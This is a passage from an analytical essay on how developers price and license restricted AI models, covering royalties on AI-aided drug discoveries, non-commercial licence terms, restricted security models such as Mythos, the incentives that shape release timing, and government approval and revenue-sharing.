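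Before a developer can take a share of a discovery, someone has to decide whether its model contributed. The model might have proposed the winning molecule, summarised the papers that inspired it, or corrected an error in the laboratory's software. Under a flat 1% royalty, the developer takes the same share in all three cases. The law firm Foley Hoag warns in *The AI Tools Speeding Up Drug Discovery Come With Risky Fine Print* (2026) that licences often leave words such as "derivatives" and "commercial" so vague that reasonable people could disagree about what they cover.

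Patent law makes the problem worse. Jones Day's *AI Meets The Lab* (2026) explains that the main patent offices require a human inventor, and that naming the wrong inventor can invalidate a patent. A drug company therefore has good reason to emphasise what its scientists did. A developer claiming a royalty would want to prove how much the model did, but that evidence could weaken the patent that produces the revenue.

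Other suppliers may want a share too. If ten of them each take 1% of a drug's $50 million revenue, they receive $5 million in total. A company that expected a profit of $4 million before royalties would then lose $1 million and abandon the drug, even though each claim was small. The legal scholars Michael Heller and Rebecca Eisenberg warned of this accumulation of claims in biomedical research in 1998. A contract can cap the total royalties, but this works only if all ten suppliers accept the cap. With a 3% cap, each supplier would get 0.3% of revenue, and the company would keep $2.5 million in profit.

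Even one royalty can make a worthwhile project unprofitable. Suppose a project would bring in $50 million and cost $49.7 million. The company would make $300,000, but if it owed $500,000 in royalties, it would lose $200,000. The developer could avoid this by taking a share of profit instead, but profit is easier to understate than sales, so the developer would need to inspect more of the company's accounts.

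Those inspections can expose secrets. Schrödinger may inspect a customer's records once a year during the contract and for three years afterwards. Drugs often take ten years or more to reach the market, so a royalty on them would require keeping records for much longer. If Anthropic kept a defender's traffic for ten years instead of 30 days to support a royalty claim, the stored traffic would describe flaws that some users had never fixed, making it a valuable target for thieves. An independent auditor could check sales without seeing that traffic, but sales figures don't show whether the model helped.

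A fee that rises with the size of the customer avoids most of these problems. ERS Genomics (2026), which licenses patents on the gene-editing method CRISPR, offers a much lower annual fee to new companies with no revenue or early investment. They can keep it for up to three years, and move to a standard or commercial licence once they earn significant revenue or raise money. Nobody has to work out which product came from which experiment. The fee is less closely tied to the tool's value than a royalty would be, since a company may grow for unrelated reasons, but it still gives start-ups cheap access. A developer that vets its customers already collects much of the information needed to set such a fee.

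### What AI developers allow

AI developers have so far relied more on limits to commercial use than on royalties. In December 2024, OpenAI invited safety researchers to use forthcoming models, including o3-mini, through its API under its *Early Access Terms* (2024). They could use the models only for safety research and could not train other models on the output. OpenAI set no special fee in these terms and claimed no share in the results, although it could freely use any feedback. Applications closed on January 10, 2025, according to OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing*.

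Google DeepMind released the weights of AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins and other biological molecules, in November 2024 (The Decoder, *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use*, 2024). Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3* access rules let researchers at universities, non-profit organisations and government bodies apply for the weights free of charge. These researchers may not use the weights or the predictions in commercial activities, including research on a company's behalf.

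Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Model Parameters Terms of Use* (2025) exclude companies from using AlphaGenome, a model of how DNA controls gene activity, even for non-commercial work. Google does not claim to own the model's predictions, but ownership is of limited use to a university if it cannot give a company any rights in them.

EvolutionaryScale, which develops protein models, makes it easier to move from non-commercial to commercial use. Its *Terms of Use* (2025) give non-commercial users free access to its models over the internet and let anyone with commercial plans ask for a commercial licence. Users need that licence to sell predictions as a service or patent them for drug development.

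OpenAI prices its restricted life-science model more like an ordinary product. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026) announced that the model would leave preview in September and that published prices would apply from October 5. Ten days later, OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* offered eligible university laboratories sponsored access. OpenAI thus gives academic scientists better terms from the start, rather than basing fees on who later profits.

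| Arrangement | Charge for access and use | Rule about results | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2024 early access | No special fee | Safety research only | Closed to applicants |
| AlphaFold 3 weights | Free to approved users | No commercial use | In force |
| AlphaGenome weights | Free to non-commercial users | No commercial use | In force |
| EvolutionaryScale's free access | Free | Commercial use needs another licence | Terms date from January 2025 |
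| Schrödinger's non-commercial licence | Lower than the commercial price | Users must publish, and pay if they patent | In force |
| GPT-Rosalind | Per token, with sponsored academic access | No royalty in the published prices | In force |
| OpenAI's drug royalties | Possibly free | A share of successful drugs | An idea only |

### OpenAI's plan to share in discoveries

Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, predicted in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026) that as AI moved into fields such as drug discovery, licensing and payment by outcome would let OpenAI share in the value created. The Information reported that at a panel in Davos, she gave the example of OpenAI taking a licence to a drug that a customer had discovered with OpenAI's technology.

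Some people took this to mean that OpenAI would claim part of whatever its users invented. Kevin Weil of OpenAI denied it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI clarifies it won't claim ownership of user discoveries*. He said that large organisations had shown interest in such partnerships, but that OpenAI had none and any future ones would be individual agreements with companies. In Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says OpenAI May Back Firms Using AI for Drug Discovery* (2026), chief executive Sam Altman suggested that OpenAI might pay a drug company's model costs in return for a royalty, but he also said that no such deals existed. PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Explores New Economics for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* presents the idea as sharing risk instead of just selling computing.

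Altman's proposal sets F and p to zero in the formula and relies entirely on r. Suppose OpenAI gives 50 drug companies $20,000 of use each, worth $1 million in total at list price, and one of them brings in $50 million from selling a drug. A 2% royalty would recover the $1 million. If the sales came ten years later and OpenAI could have earned 10% a year on the money elsewhere, it would need about $2.6 million, or a royalty of 5.2%. The delay matters because OpenAI has to pay for processors now.

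The offer would also attract the wrong companies. At 5.2%, a company that saw a one-in-ten chance of producing the $50 million drug would expect to pay $260,000 in royalties, so it would rather buy its tokens for $20,000. A company that saw a one-in-1,000 chance would expect to pay only $2,600, so it would accept the royalty. Unless OpenAI could judge drugs as well as a specialist investor can, it would fund the projects whose owners had the least faith in them. Albergotti (2026) predicts in *Why OpenAI’s drug royalties proposal won’t work* that the proposal will fail. That seems likely for ordinary models, since a promising company can pay OpenAI or a rival for tokens instead.

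Royalties make more sense when the developer does part of the research. In the most common deal for specialist life-science models, according to Mondaq's *Proprietary Data And Specialist AI*, the model's owner runs the analysis and gives the drug company the findings but no access to the model. The owner then knows what it contributed and has chosen the project. This arrangement would also suit a dangerous model, because the customer gets a candidate drug without being able to use the model to design a weapon.

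### Four cases near the boundary

Any separate fee for commercial use needs a definition of "commercial", and existing definitions differ. Google looks first at the user's type of organisation, while EvolutionaryScale looks mainly at the purpose of the work. NIH distinguishes internal use from selling a product or service. The table applies these rules, which were written for biology, to four users of a restricted model.

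| User | Google's AlphaGenome rule | EvolutionaryScale's free terms | NIH's distinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bank scans its own software | Not allowed | Not allowed | A fee but no royalty |
| A security firm sells scans | Not allowed | Not allowed | A royalty is acceptable |
| A university patents a finding | Not allowed if a company gets rights in the output | Not allowed if the patent is for drug development | No royalty on the finding |
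| A volunteer earns a bug bounty | Unclear | Not allowed if the money was the aim | No royalty on the report |

The bank is a commercial organisation, but it should pay only the access and usage fees, with no royalty, because it sells nothing that the model made. A 1% share of its total revenue would be unreasonable, since almost all of that revenue has nothing to do with the scan. A royalty couldn't be based on the break-ins the scan prevented either, because nobody can measure them.

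The security firm sells the model's work directly, so a royalty would be consistent with NIH's reasoning. But the usage fee already rises with the firm's sales. If each scan uses $200 of tokens and the firm sells 500 scans, the developer receives $100,000. A 5% royalty on a $1,000 scan would add $50, and the firm would probably pass some of this on to clients such as small water utilities. A developer that wants to help those clients should charge only the usage fee.

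The university is harder to classify because its plans can change halfway through a project. Foley Hoag gives the example of a professor who uses AlphaFold's online service to help design a molecule in a project funded by a biotechnology company. If the company gets rights to the result, the work may no longer count as non-commercial, even though the professor works for a university. A ban on commercial use then leaves the university with a discovery it cannot license. A known price for converting to commercial use would solve this, but the fee should be due when the university receives money from the discovery, not when it files a patent. If the patent brought in $200,000, a 1% royalty would be $2,000, whereas the fixed charge in the Schrödinger example was $144,000.

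A bug bounty is a reward a company pays to someone who reports a flaw in its software. Suppose a volunteer uses $400 of tokens and earns a $5,000 bounty. A 1% royalty would be $50, which is probably less than the cost of collecting it. If the tokens came from a free credit, the developer could ask the volunteer to repay the $400 from the bounty, which would leave $4,600. Even that may not be worth the trouble, since the volunteer earned the bounty by doing the kind of work the credit is meant to support.

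Under a strict definition of noncommercial use, people who earn nothing can still count as commercial users. D. E. Shaw Research's *Desmond License*, for a program that simulates molecules, allows free use only for not-for-profit research that is not intended to produce results for commercial use by anyone. If a security model had the same rule, an unpaid volunteer could not use it for free to repair wolfSSL, because companies build that library into products they sell.

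A revenue threshold would settle most of these cases more simply than a better definition. If the developer charged a 1% royalty only on revenue above $1 million from a product built on the model, the volunteer and the university would owe nothing. A security company with $50 million in sales of such a product would owe $490,000. Drugs would be exempt, as NIH recommends for products that do not contain the tool.

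### Why non-commercial does not mean safe

None of these definitions measures the danger of giving someone access. A terrorist may have no interest in profit, and a well-meaning student can lose a password. The bank has a commercial motive, but its work is safe and useful. A developer that admitted every non-commercial applicant and no companies would shut out many of the best defenders and still not keep out the most dangerous attackers.

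Safety research can be hazardous. OpenAI's 2024 programme encouraged researchers to build controlled demonstrations of how its models could cause significant harm. Such work helps developers improve their safeguards, and the researchers may earn nothing from it. But a thief could use a successful demonstration as instructions.

Existing licences partly reflect the difference. Google bans AlphaGenome users from dangerous activities in a separate clause from the one on commercial work. EvolutionaryScale requires its non-commercial users to disclose any work on "sequences of concern", biologists' term for genetic or protein sequences that could contribute to a toxin or a disease. The company may then limit what those users do.

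Other non-commercial terms would make a restricted model more dangerous. Schrödinger requires universities on its cheaper licence to publish their results, which is a reasonable exchange for a discount on ordinary chemistry software. The same condition on a security model could force a researcher to publish a working attack before anyone had fixed the flaw. NIH considers a delay of 30 to 60 days reasonable while a university files a patent, but an overworked maintainer may need longer to write a patch. No delay makes it safe to publish the design of a more infectious virus. For restricted models, the decision to publish should depend on how dangerous the result is, not on how much the user paid.

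Sharing model weights raises a similar problem. Each copy of AlphaFold 3's weights contains an identifier linked to the person who requested it, which may help Google trace a leak but cannot undo it. AlphaGenome users may pass the weights to another non-commercial organisation without Google's approval, as long as they pass on the terms too. That is sensible for a research tool of modest danger, but if a model could help someone design a weapon, the developer would have to vet each new recipient itself, including non-commercial ones.

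## How charging affects the developer's decisions

Charging for access to a restricted model can affect when, if ever, the developer offers it to everyone. Income from approved users helps pay for training, so the developer has less need to rush a dangerous model onto general sale. But customers may pay more for a model they believe is dangerous, and even more while their rivals cannot have it. The developer could then profit from exaggerating the danger or restricting access for too long.

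### A simple comparison

In an invented example, a developer is planning the next three months. General release would earn $100 million but carry an expected loss of $50 million from lawsuits, lost customers and government penalties. Release is therefore worth $50 million to the developer while the danger lasts and $100 million afterwards.

| Situation | Restricted sales earn | General release is worth | Decision |
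|---|---|---|---|
| Danger remains | $10 million | $50 million | Releases |
| Danger remains | $60 million | $50 million | Waits |
| Danger has passed | $60 million | $100 million | Releases |
| Danger has passed | $120 million | $100 million | Keeps the restriction |

Restricted income delays release both in the second row, when the model is still dangerous, and in the fourth, when it no longer is. In this example, any income between $50 million and $100 million makes the developer wait while the model is dangerous and release it afterwards. Nobody could confidently set a real charge to produce income in that range, because the expected loss is a guess.

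Delay is expensive for developers because they earn most of a leading model's revenue within months. Willison (2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, who argues that every week of delay shortens the time developers have to recover their training costs. Ball adds that nobody builds $100 billion data centres to serve only the hundred or so companies a government might approve.

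In 2026, income from restricted access was probably too small to affect a developer's decisions. If each of the roughly 200 Glasswing participants had spent $1 million on Mythos in the first half of the year, the total would have been about $200 million, or about 1.2% of Anthropic's revenue. Credits covered much of their use, so the true figure was probably lower.

Reputation may have mattered more. Fortune (2026) called it unusual for a company preparing to sell shares to hold back its best model, but said the decision could pay off in the long run. By September, both leading developers were trying to convince investors that they were growing fast and governments that their models were acceptably safe, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A serious attack using a newly released model would damage both efforts, adding to the expected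 loss from release.

### When outsiders bear the harm

The $50 million in the example is only the developer's own loss. If H is the total expected harm and s is the share that the developer bears, it releases the model when:

G − sH > R

G is the developer's earnings from general release, and R is its earnings from restricted sales. Let H be $200 million, so the developer bears a quarter of it.

If the developer bore only 5% of the harm, its expected loss would fall to $10 million and general release would be worth $90 million to it. It would no longer delay release to earn $60 million from restricted sales, even though outsiders would face an expected loss of $190 million. If it bore all the harm, it would expect to lose $100 million from general release, so it would wait even if restricted sales earned nothing.

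Liability is therefore a more dependable reason to wait than income from restricted sales. Even if those sales bring in only $10 million, the developer waits as long as it bears more than 45% of the harm. But liability, like deposits and insurance, has less effect on the largest catastrophes, because no company could pay for them.

Full liability can also delay release too long, because the developer doesn't collect all the benefits. If ordinary users would gain $150 million beyond what they paid, release would do $50 million more good than harm. A developer that had to pay for all the harm would still refuse to release the system, since it would count the $200 million of harm but not its users' $150 million gain.

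### Whether exaggeration pays

*What if Anthropic Might Have Found a Better Business Model*, a speculative essay from the newsletter pipnet, describes a hypothetical developer that charges large companies for a 90-day preview of a model that threatens their systems. Companies that don't pay will be unprepared when the model goes on sale, even though the developer makes no threat. Buyers can't get a second opinion because only the developer knows what the model can do. The essay compares this to "selling the map to the minefield", but says Anthropic was then providing the service for free.

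Buyers of Mythos Preview could check more than the essay assumes, because they ran the model on their own code. In tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, the model completed one simulated attack in three of ten attempts and got stuck in another. The institute concluded that the model could attack poorly defended systems on its own, but expected it to struggle against strong defences. The blogger thezvi, who describes these results in *Claude Mythos #3*, argues that developers play down dangers more often than they exaggerate them, and that Anthropic would have attracted far more attention by releasing the model.

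These checks make it risky for a developer to lie about what its model can do today, but they are less useful against one that keeps saying its safeguards need a little more work. A developer would find it harder to prolong a restriction if it announced at the start what would end it, such as a rival publicly releasing a model that is just as useful to attackers.

A developer might also earn more by keeping a model to itself. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argues that a company with a narrow lead might use its best model to build products that competitors cannot match. The company would lose much of its income from selling access through an API, which would be a serious loss before a share sale. Sam Altman of OpenAI has rejected the idea. In August Anthropic had no plan to release an internal model that appeared stronger than Mythos, according to Axios'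 *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The news came from a report on the risks of Anthropic's models, so it doesn't show that the company was hoarding the model. A cap on the price of restricted access would not limit profits from private use, and a very strict cap could make private use more attractive.

### Safety, scarcity or publicity

Critics said in April that Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview for reasons other than safety. In a Financial Times commentary, *Anthropic's Mythos cyber scare signals the economics of AI scarcity*, Waters reported Bruce Schneier's view that Anthropic could not have met demand for the model if access had been unrestricted. Waters thought the $100 million of credits might answer accusations of profiteering, but that outsiders could not tell self-interest from caution.

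*Release tension* (The Economist, 2026) took the model's high price as a sign that it put a heavy load on Anthropic's servers. It also described two other commercial benefits of restricting access. Restriction makes it harder for rivals to copy a model by distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. It also keeps the model from companies that build applications on other firms' models, so customers may switch to the developer's own tools.

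Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* says that cheap copies made through distillation would limit what Anthropic could charge. Anthropic had accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's abilities. The article still supports using Mythos to find and fix flaws before attackers find them. Marcus is more critical in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, and sees a seven-year pattern of "scare, hype, release".

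Lee (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* that Anthropic said it had restricted the model purely for safety. When the White House cited the computing shortage in objecting to wider access, an Anthropic spokesperson replied, "Compute is not a constraint". The company's later decisions are better evidence than either side's statements.

| Main reason for the restriction | What Anthropic would probably do | What it did |
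|---|---|---|
| Safety | Sell the model for ordinary work once safeguards were ready, and keep dangerous uses restricted | Released Fable 5 in June with safeguards, and kept Mythos 5 for approved users |
| Scarce computing | Limit all heavy use, and keep the price high until more processors arrived | Cut the price by 60% in June, but limited Fable 5 in subscriptions |
| Publicity | Give warnings that outside tests did not support, then release much the same model | Released a similar model after nine weeks, but outside tests had confirmed serious abilities |

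Since June, safety has been the best explanation for the remaining restriction. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so a shortage of processors can't explain why customers need approval to use it for writing exploits but not for writing fiction. Anthropic also wasn't charging for exclusivity, since Mythos customers paid the same price as everyone else.

In April, though, Anthropic withheld the model even for harmless work. Unfinished safeguards or a lack of processors could explain this. Before the June release, the company tested Fable 5 with internal and external attacks, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). But computing capacity still limited how Anthropic sold the model. iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* reports that the company planned to restore Fable 5 to subscriptions only when "sufficient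 capacity allows".

The price cut is only weak evidence that the developer had enough processors. A company short of processors would normally keep its price up, but Mythos 5 may have cost less to run than Mythos Preview, which could explain a lower price even during a shortage.

OpenAI's behaviour is more useful evidence, because it restricted its own security models even though it had told investors in April that it had a computing advantage over Anthropic. In September it said that it would release Astra widely but at first keep the strongest hacking abilities for trusted testers. A shortage of computing power is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation for either company's restrictions. OpenAI might have copied a successful publicity campaign, which is hard to rule out because an accurate warning also attracts attention.

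### Excluded companies

Approved users gained an advantage. The Economist reported that an Asian bank's board called in its chief executive to explain how the bank could get Mythos, after JPMorganChase was the only bank on the first list of approved users. Waters expected software companies to lose customers if their rivals could call a product "Mythos-vetted" and they could not.

Charging for early access lets a developer sell exclusivity as well as the model. For example, three rival security firms might each gain $1 million from access if all three had it. If only one had it, that firm would also take $4 million of business from the other two. The developer could charge the three firms $3 million altogether, or charge one firm $5 million for exclusive access. The exclusive deal would earn the developer more, but the public would get one improved product instead of three, and the $4 million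 would only move between firms.

Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's published prices include a fee for exclusivity. A promise to admit every qualified firm doing the same kind of work, on the same terms, would keep such fees out of private contracts. The promise wouldn't help a firm admitted three months after its competitors, which is a reason to admit competitors at the same time when the developer can vet them quickly enough.

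### Excluded countries

Leicht argues in *Cut Off* that security concerns, scarce computing power and American policy will together keep the best models from most of the world. Countries with many customers have less bargaining power with AI developers than they had with software companies, because serving each new user takes scarce processors.

Leicht doesn't expect falling costs to solve this, because the newest models stay expensive. The US government might also give American firms priority for scarce capacity, or use access as a bargaining tool in unrelated disputes. Leicht fears a division into "haves and have-nots" that differ greatly in wealth and safety.

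Leicht proposes that allied countries offer developers cheap energy or other favourable terms for data centres in return for contracts that guarantee access. A developer that broke such a contract could lose the power supply to an expensive data centre. The favourable terms would be a form of payment for access, though small or poor countries have less to offer.

Events have supported part of Leicht's forecast. The American order in June cut off foreign customers regardless of what they could pay. But general release followed within weeks, and by November Anthropic was launching public and restricted versions together. So foreign customers still have access to the best public models for ordinary work, while the most permissive security tools remain scarce.

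RUSI expects exclusion to push countries towards their own models or downloadable Chinese ones, citing Singapore's use of Alibaba's Qwen as an example. American developers would lose customers, and American officials would lose some control over who has powerful AI. RUSI also warns against treating early access as valuable in itself. Tests before release give limited evidence of a model's value in real work, and the operator's skill and tools also matter. A country that spent its whole security budget on early access could neglect basic protections such as secure logins.

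Early access can also benefit the developer. RUSI notes that a developer that gives the US government an early look at its models may find it easier to win public contracts because of its status as a trusted partner. The developer might therefore charge the government little or nothing for access and recover the money through those contracts.

### Who should set the terms

The developer knows the most about the model, its safeguards and the spare capacity on its servers. But it also profits from its decisions about access, and an applicant it rejects may have no alternative. OpenAI's Sasha Baker acknowledged part of this problem when she told CNN that the company should not be the "sole determinants" of who gets access, as Gold reported.

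A regulator can publish criteria and hear appeals. The European Union's AI Act lets officials demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them. RUSI contrasts these published powers with the secret threshold that decides which models the US government previews. However, the European powers concern testing and don't cover which hospital gets a model or what the hospital pays.

A government can instead bargain as a large customer, over terms that both sides want more than a discount. In February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company's dispute with the Pentagon. By April the Treasury wanted Mythos to search its own systems for flaws, and Anthropic wanted the government to lift its blacklisting of the company, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Amodei meets Wiles and Bessent at the White House*.

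The government's roles as regulator and customer soon conflicted. Anthropic planned to expand access from about 50 organisations to 120, and the White House objected. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that officials were worried about misuse and about new users slowing the government's own work with the model. The second worry is a customer's, and it would apply even if the new users posed no risk of misuse. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* adds that officials thought Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors.

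Anthropic added 150 organisations about a month later, so the objection at most delayed the expansion. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) quotes Jessica Tillipman, a scholar of government procurement, on the danger of "regulating by contract". An agency that negotiates one contract can end up setting policy for the whole government. Other agencies then seek exceptions because they don't want to be bound by a deal they didn't help negotiate.

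Competition limits prices without anyone having to calculate a fair price. It can also end a restriction that is no longer needed. thezvi thought that Anthropic might keep Mythos restricted after the danger had passed unless OpenAI released something similar. But a rival can also force a developer to release a model too early.

In the earlier example, the developer with $60 million of restricted sales waits because general release is worth only $50 million. Now suppose a rival may release a similar model first. If that happens, the developer loses most of its restricted sales and earns only $35 million in total, including what it makes by following the rival onto the market. With a chance q of this happening, waiting is worth:

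60 − 25q

This exceeds $50 million only if q is below 40%. Above 40%, the developer releases a dangerous model because it expects a rival to release one, and the rival may be reasoning in the same way. Competition is therefore better suited to setting prices than to setting release dates. A common safety standard for release would let developers compete on price without rewarding the one that took the greatest risk.

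### Approval without a published price

The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the US government already decides when developers may release their strongest models. It accepts that no single step created a licensing system. Its evidence is the June order against Anthropic, the staggered launch of GPT-5.6 and a "voluntary" framework that officials reportedly completed in August but did not publish. After what happened to Anthropic, other developers could hardly treat a government request as optional.

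The think tank concedes that the order against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It objects to the secrecy and the lack of limits, which could let a president favour one political party or a company in which his family had invested. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on models, provided they are disclosed, subject to court review and reversible by Congress.

The administration's account is different. The June executive order says it does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". In a statement included in Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), White House adviser David Sacks said the government had first asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the weakness in Fable 5's safeguards or withdraw the model. Sacks said Amodei refused and officials imposed the controls reluctantly.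 OpenAI also called its own preview voluntary, though it opposed making such a process the "long-term default".

Sacks's account could justify the order against Fable 5, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI needed approval for individual customers. Roytburg and Nolan report that officials gave feedback on the names OpenAI shared. A developer that must wait for such feedback faces something very close to a licensing requirement, even if it isn't legally defined as one.

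Price played no visible part in these decisions. OpenAI published its prices for GPT-5.6 on the day the preview began, and nothing in either side's account suggests that the government chose customers by what they would pay. The financial effect came from the delay. If a model's sales were spread evenly over six months, the 13 days between the preview and general release would account for about 7% of them, or roughly $7 million on $100 million of sales, less whatever the preview customers paid.

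### A government share of the revenue

A government that approves sales could also ask for a share of the revenue. In August 2025 the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain AI chips sold to China, in return for export licences. The government had required those licences on security grounds. In December President Trump said Nvidia could also sell China a more powerful chip, the H200, with 25% going to the government.

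The payment did nothing to make the chips safer. Taking 15% of the revenue would not remove a threat to national security, and if a sale posed no such threat, there was no security reason to hold up the licence. The size of the payment depended on revenue, not on what the buyer did with the chips, which weakens the possible defence that many sales carry some risk and taxpayers deserve compensation for it. Critics also argued that the payment amounted to a tax on exports, which the US Constitution forbids.

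The later decision on the H200 shows why the arrangement is a poor model for AI access. The government allowed a stronger chip and took a larger share. It may have had other reasons for allowing the chip, such as keeping Chinese customers dependent on American technology, but outsiders couldn't tell how much the money had influenced the decision.

For a restricted model, the effect would depend on which revenue the government took a share of. In the earlier example, the developer earns $60 million if it waits and $50 million, net of its expected loss, if it releases. If the government took 20% of restricted sales only, waiting would earn the developer $48 million, so it would release the dangerous model. The government would also have a reason to prolong the restriction, because it would collect nothing after general release.

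A share of all sales has the opposite effect. At 20%, waiting is again worth $48 million to the developer, while general release brings in $80 million, or $30 million after the $50 million expected loss, so the developer waits. But the government would collect $20 million from release and only $12 million from waiting, so officials would gain by approving the model early.

A government that owned part of a developer would face a similar conflict, because it would benefit when that company's model goes on sale and when a competitor's model is held back. RUSI reports that Trump and other officials have favoured taking stakes in AI companies, after the US government acquired 10% of the chipmaker Intel.

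A fixed charge for reviewing a model would avoid these problems. If a review costs $2 million, the developer would pay that amount whether officials approve, delay or refuse the model. A different agency could collect any broader tax for oversight, so the officials who decide on a release would not depend on it for revenue.
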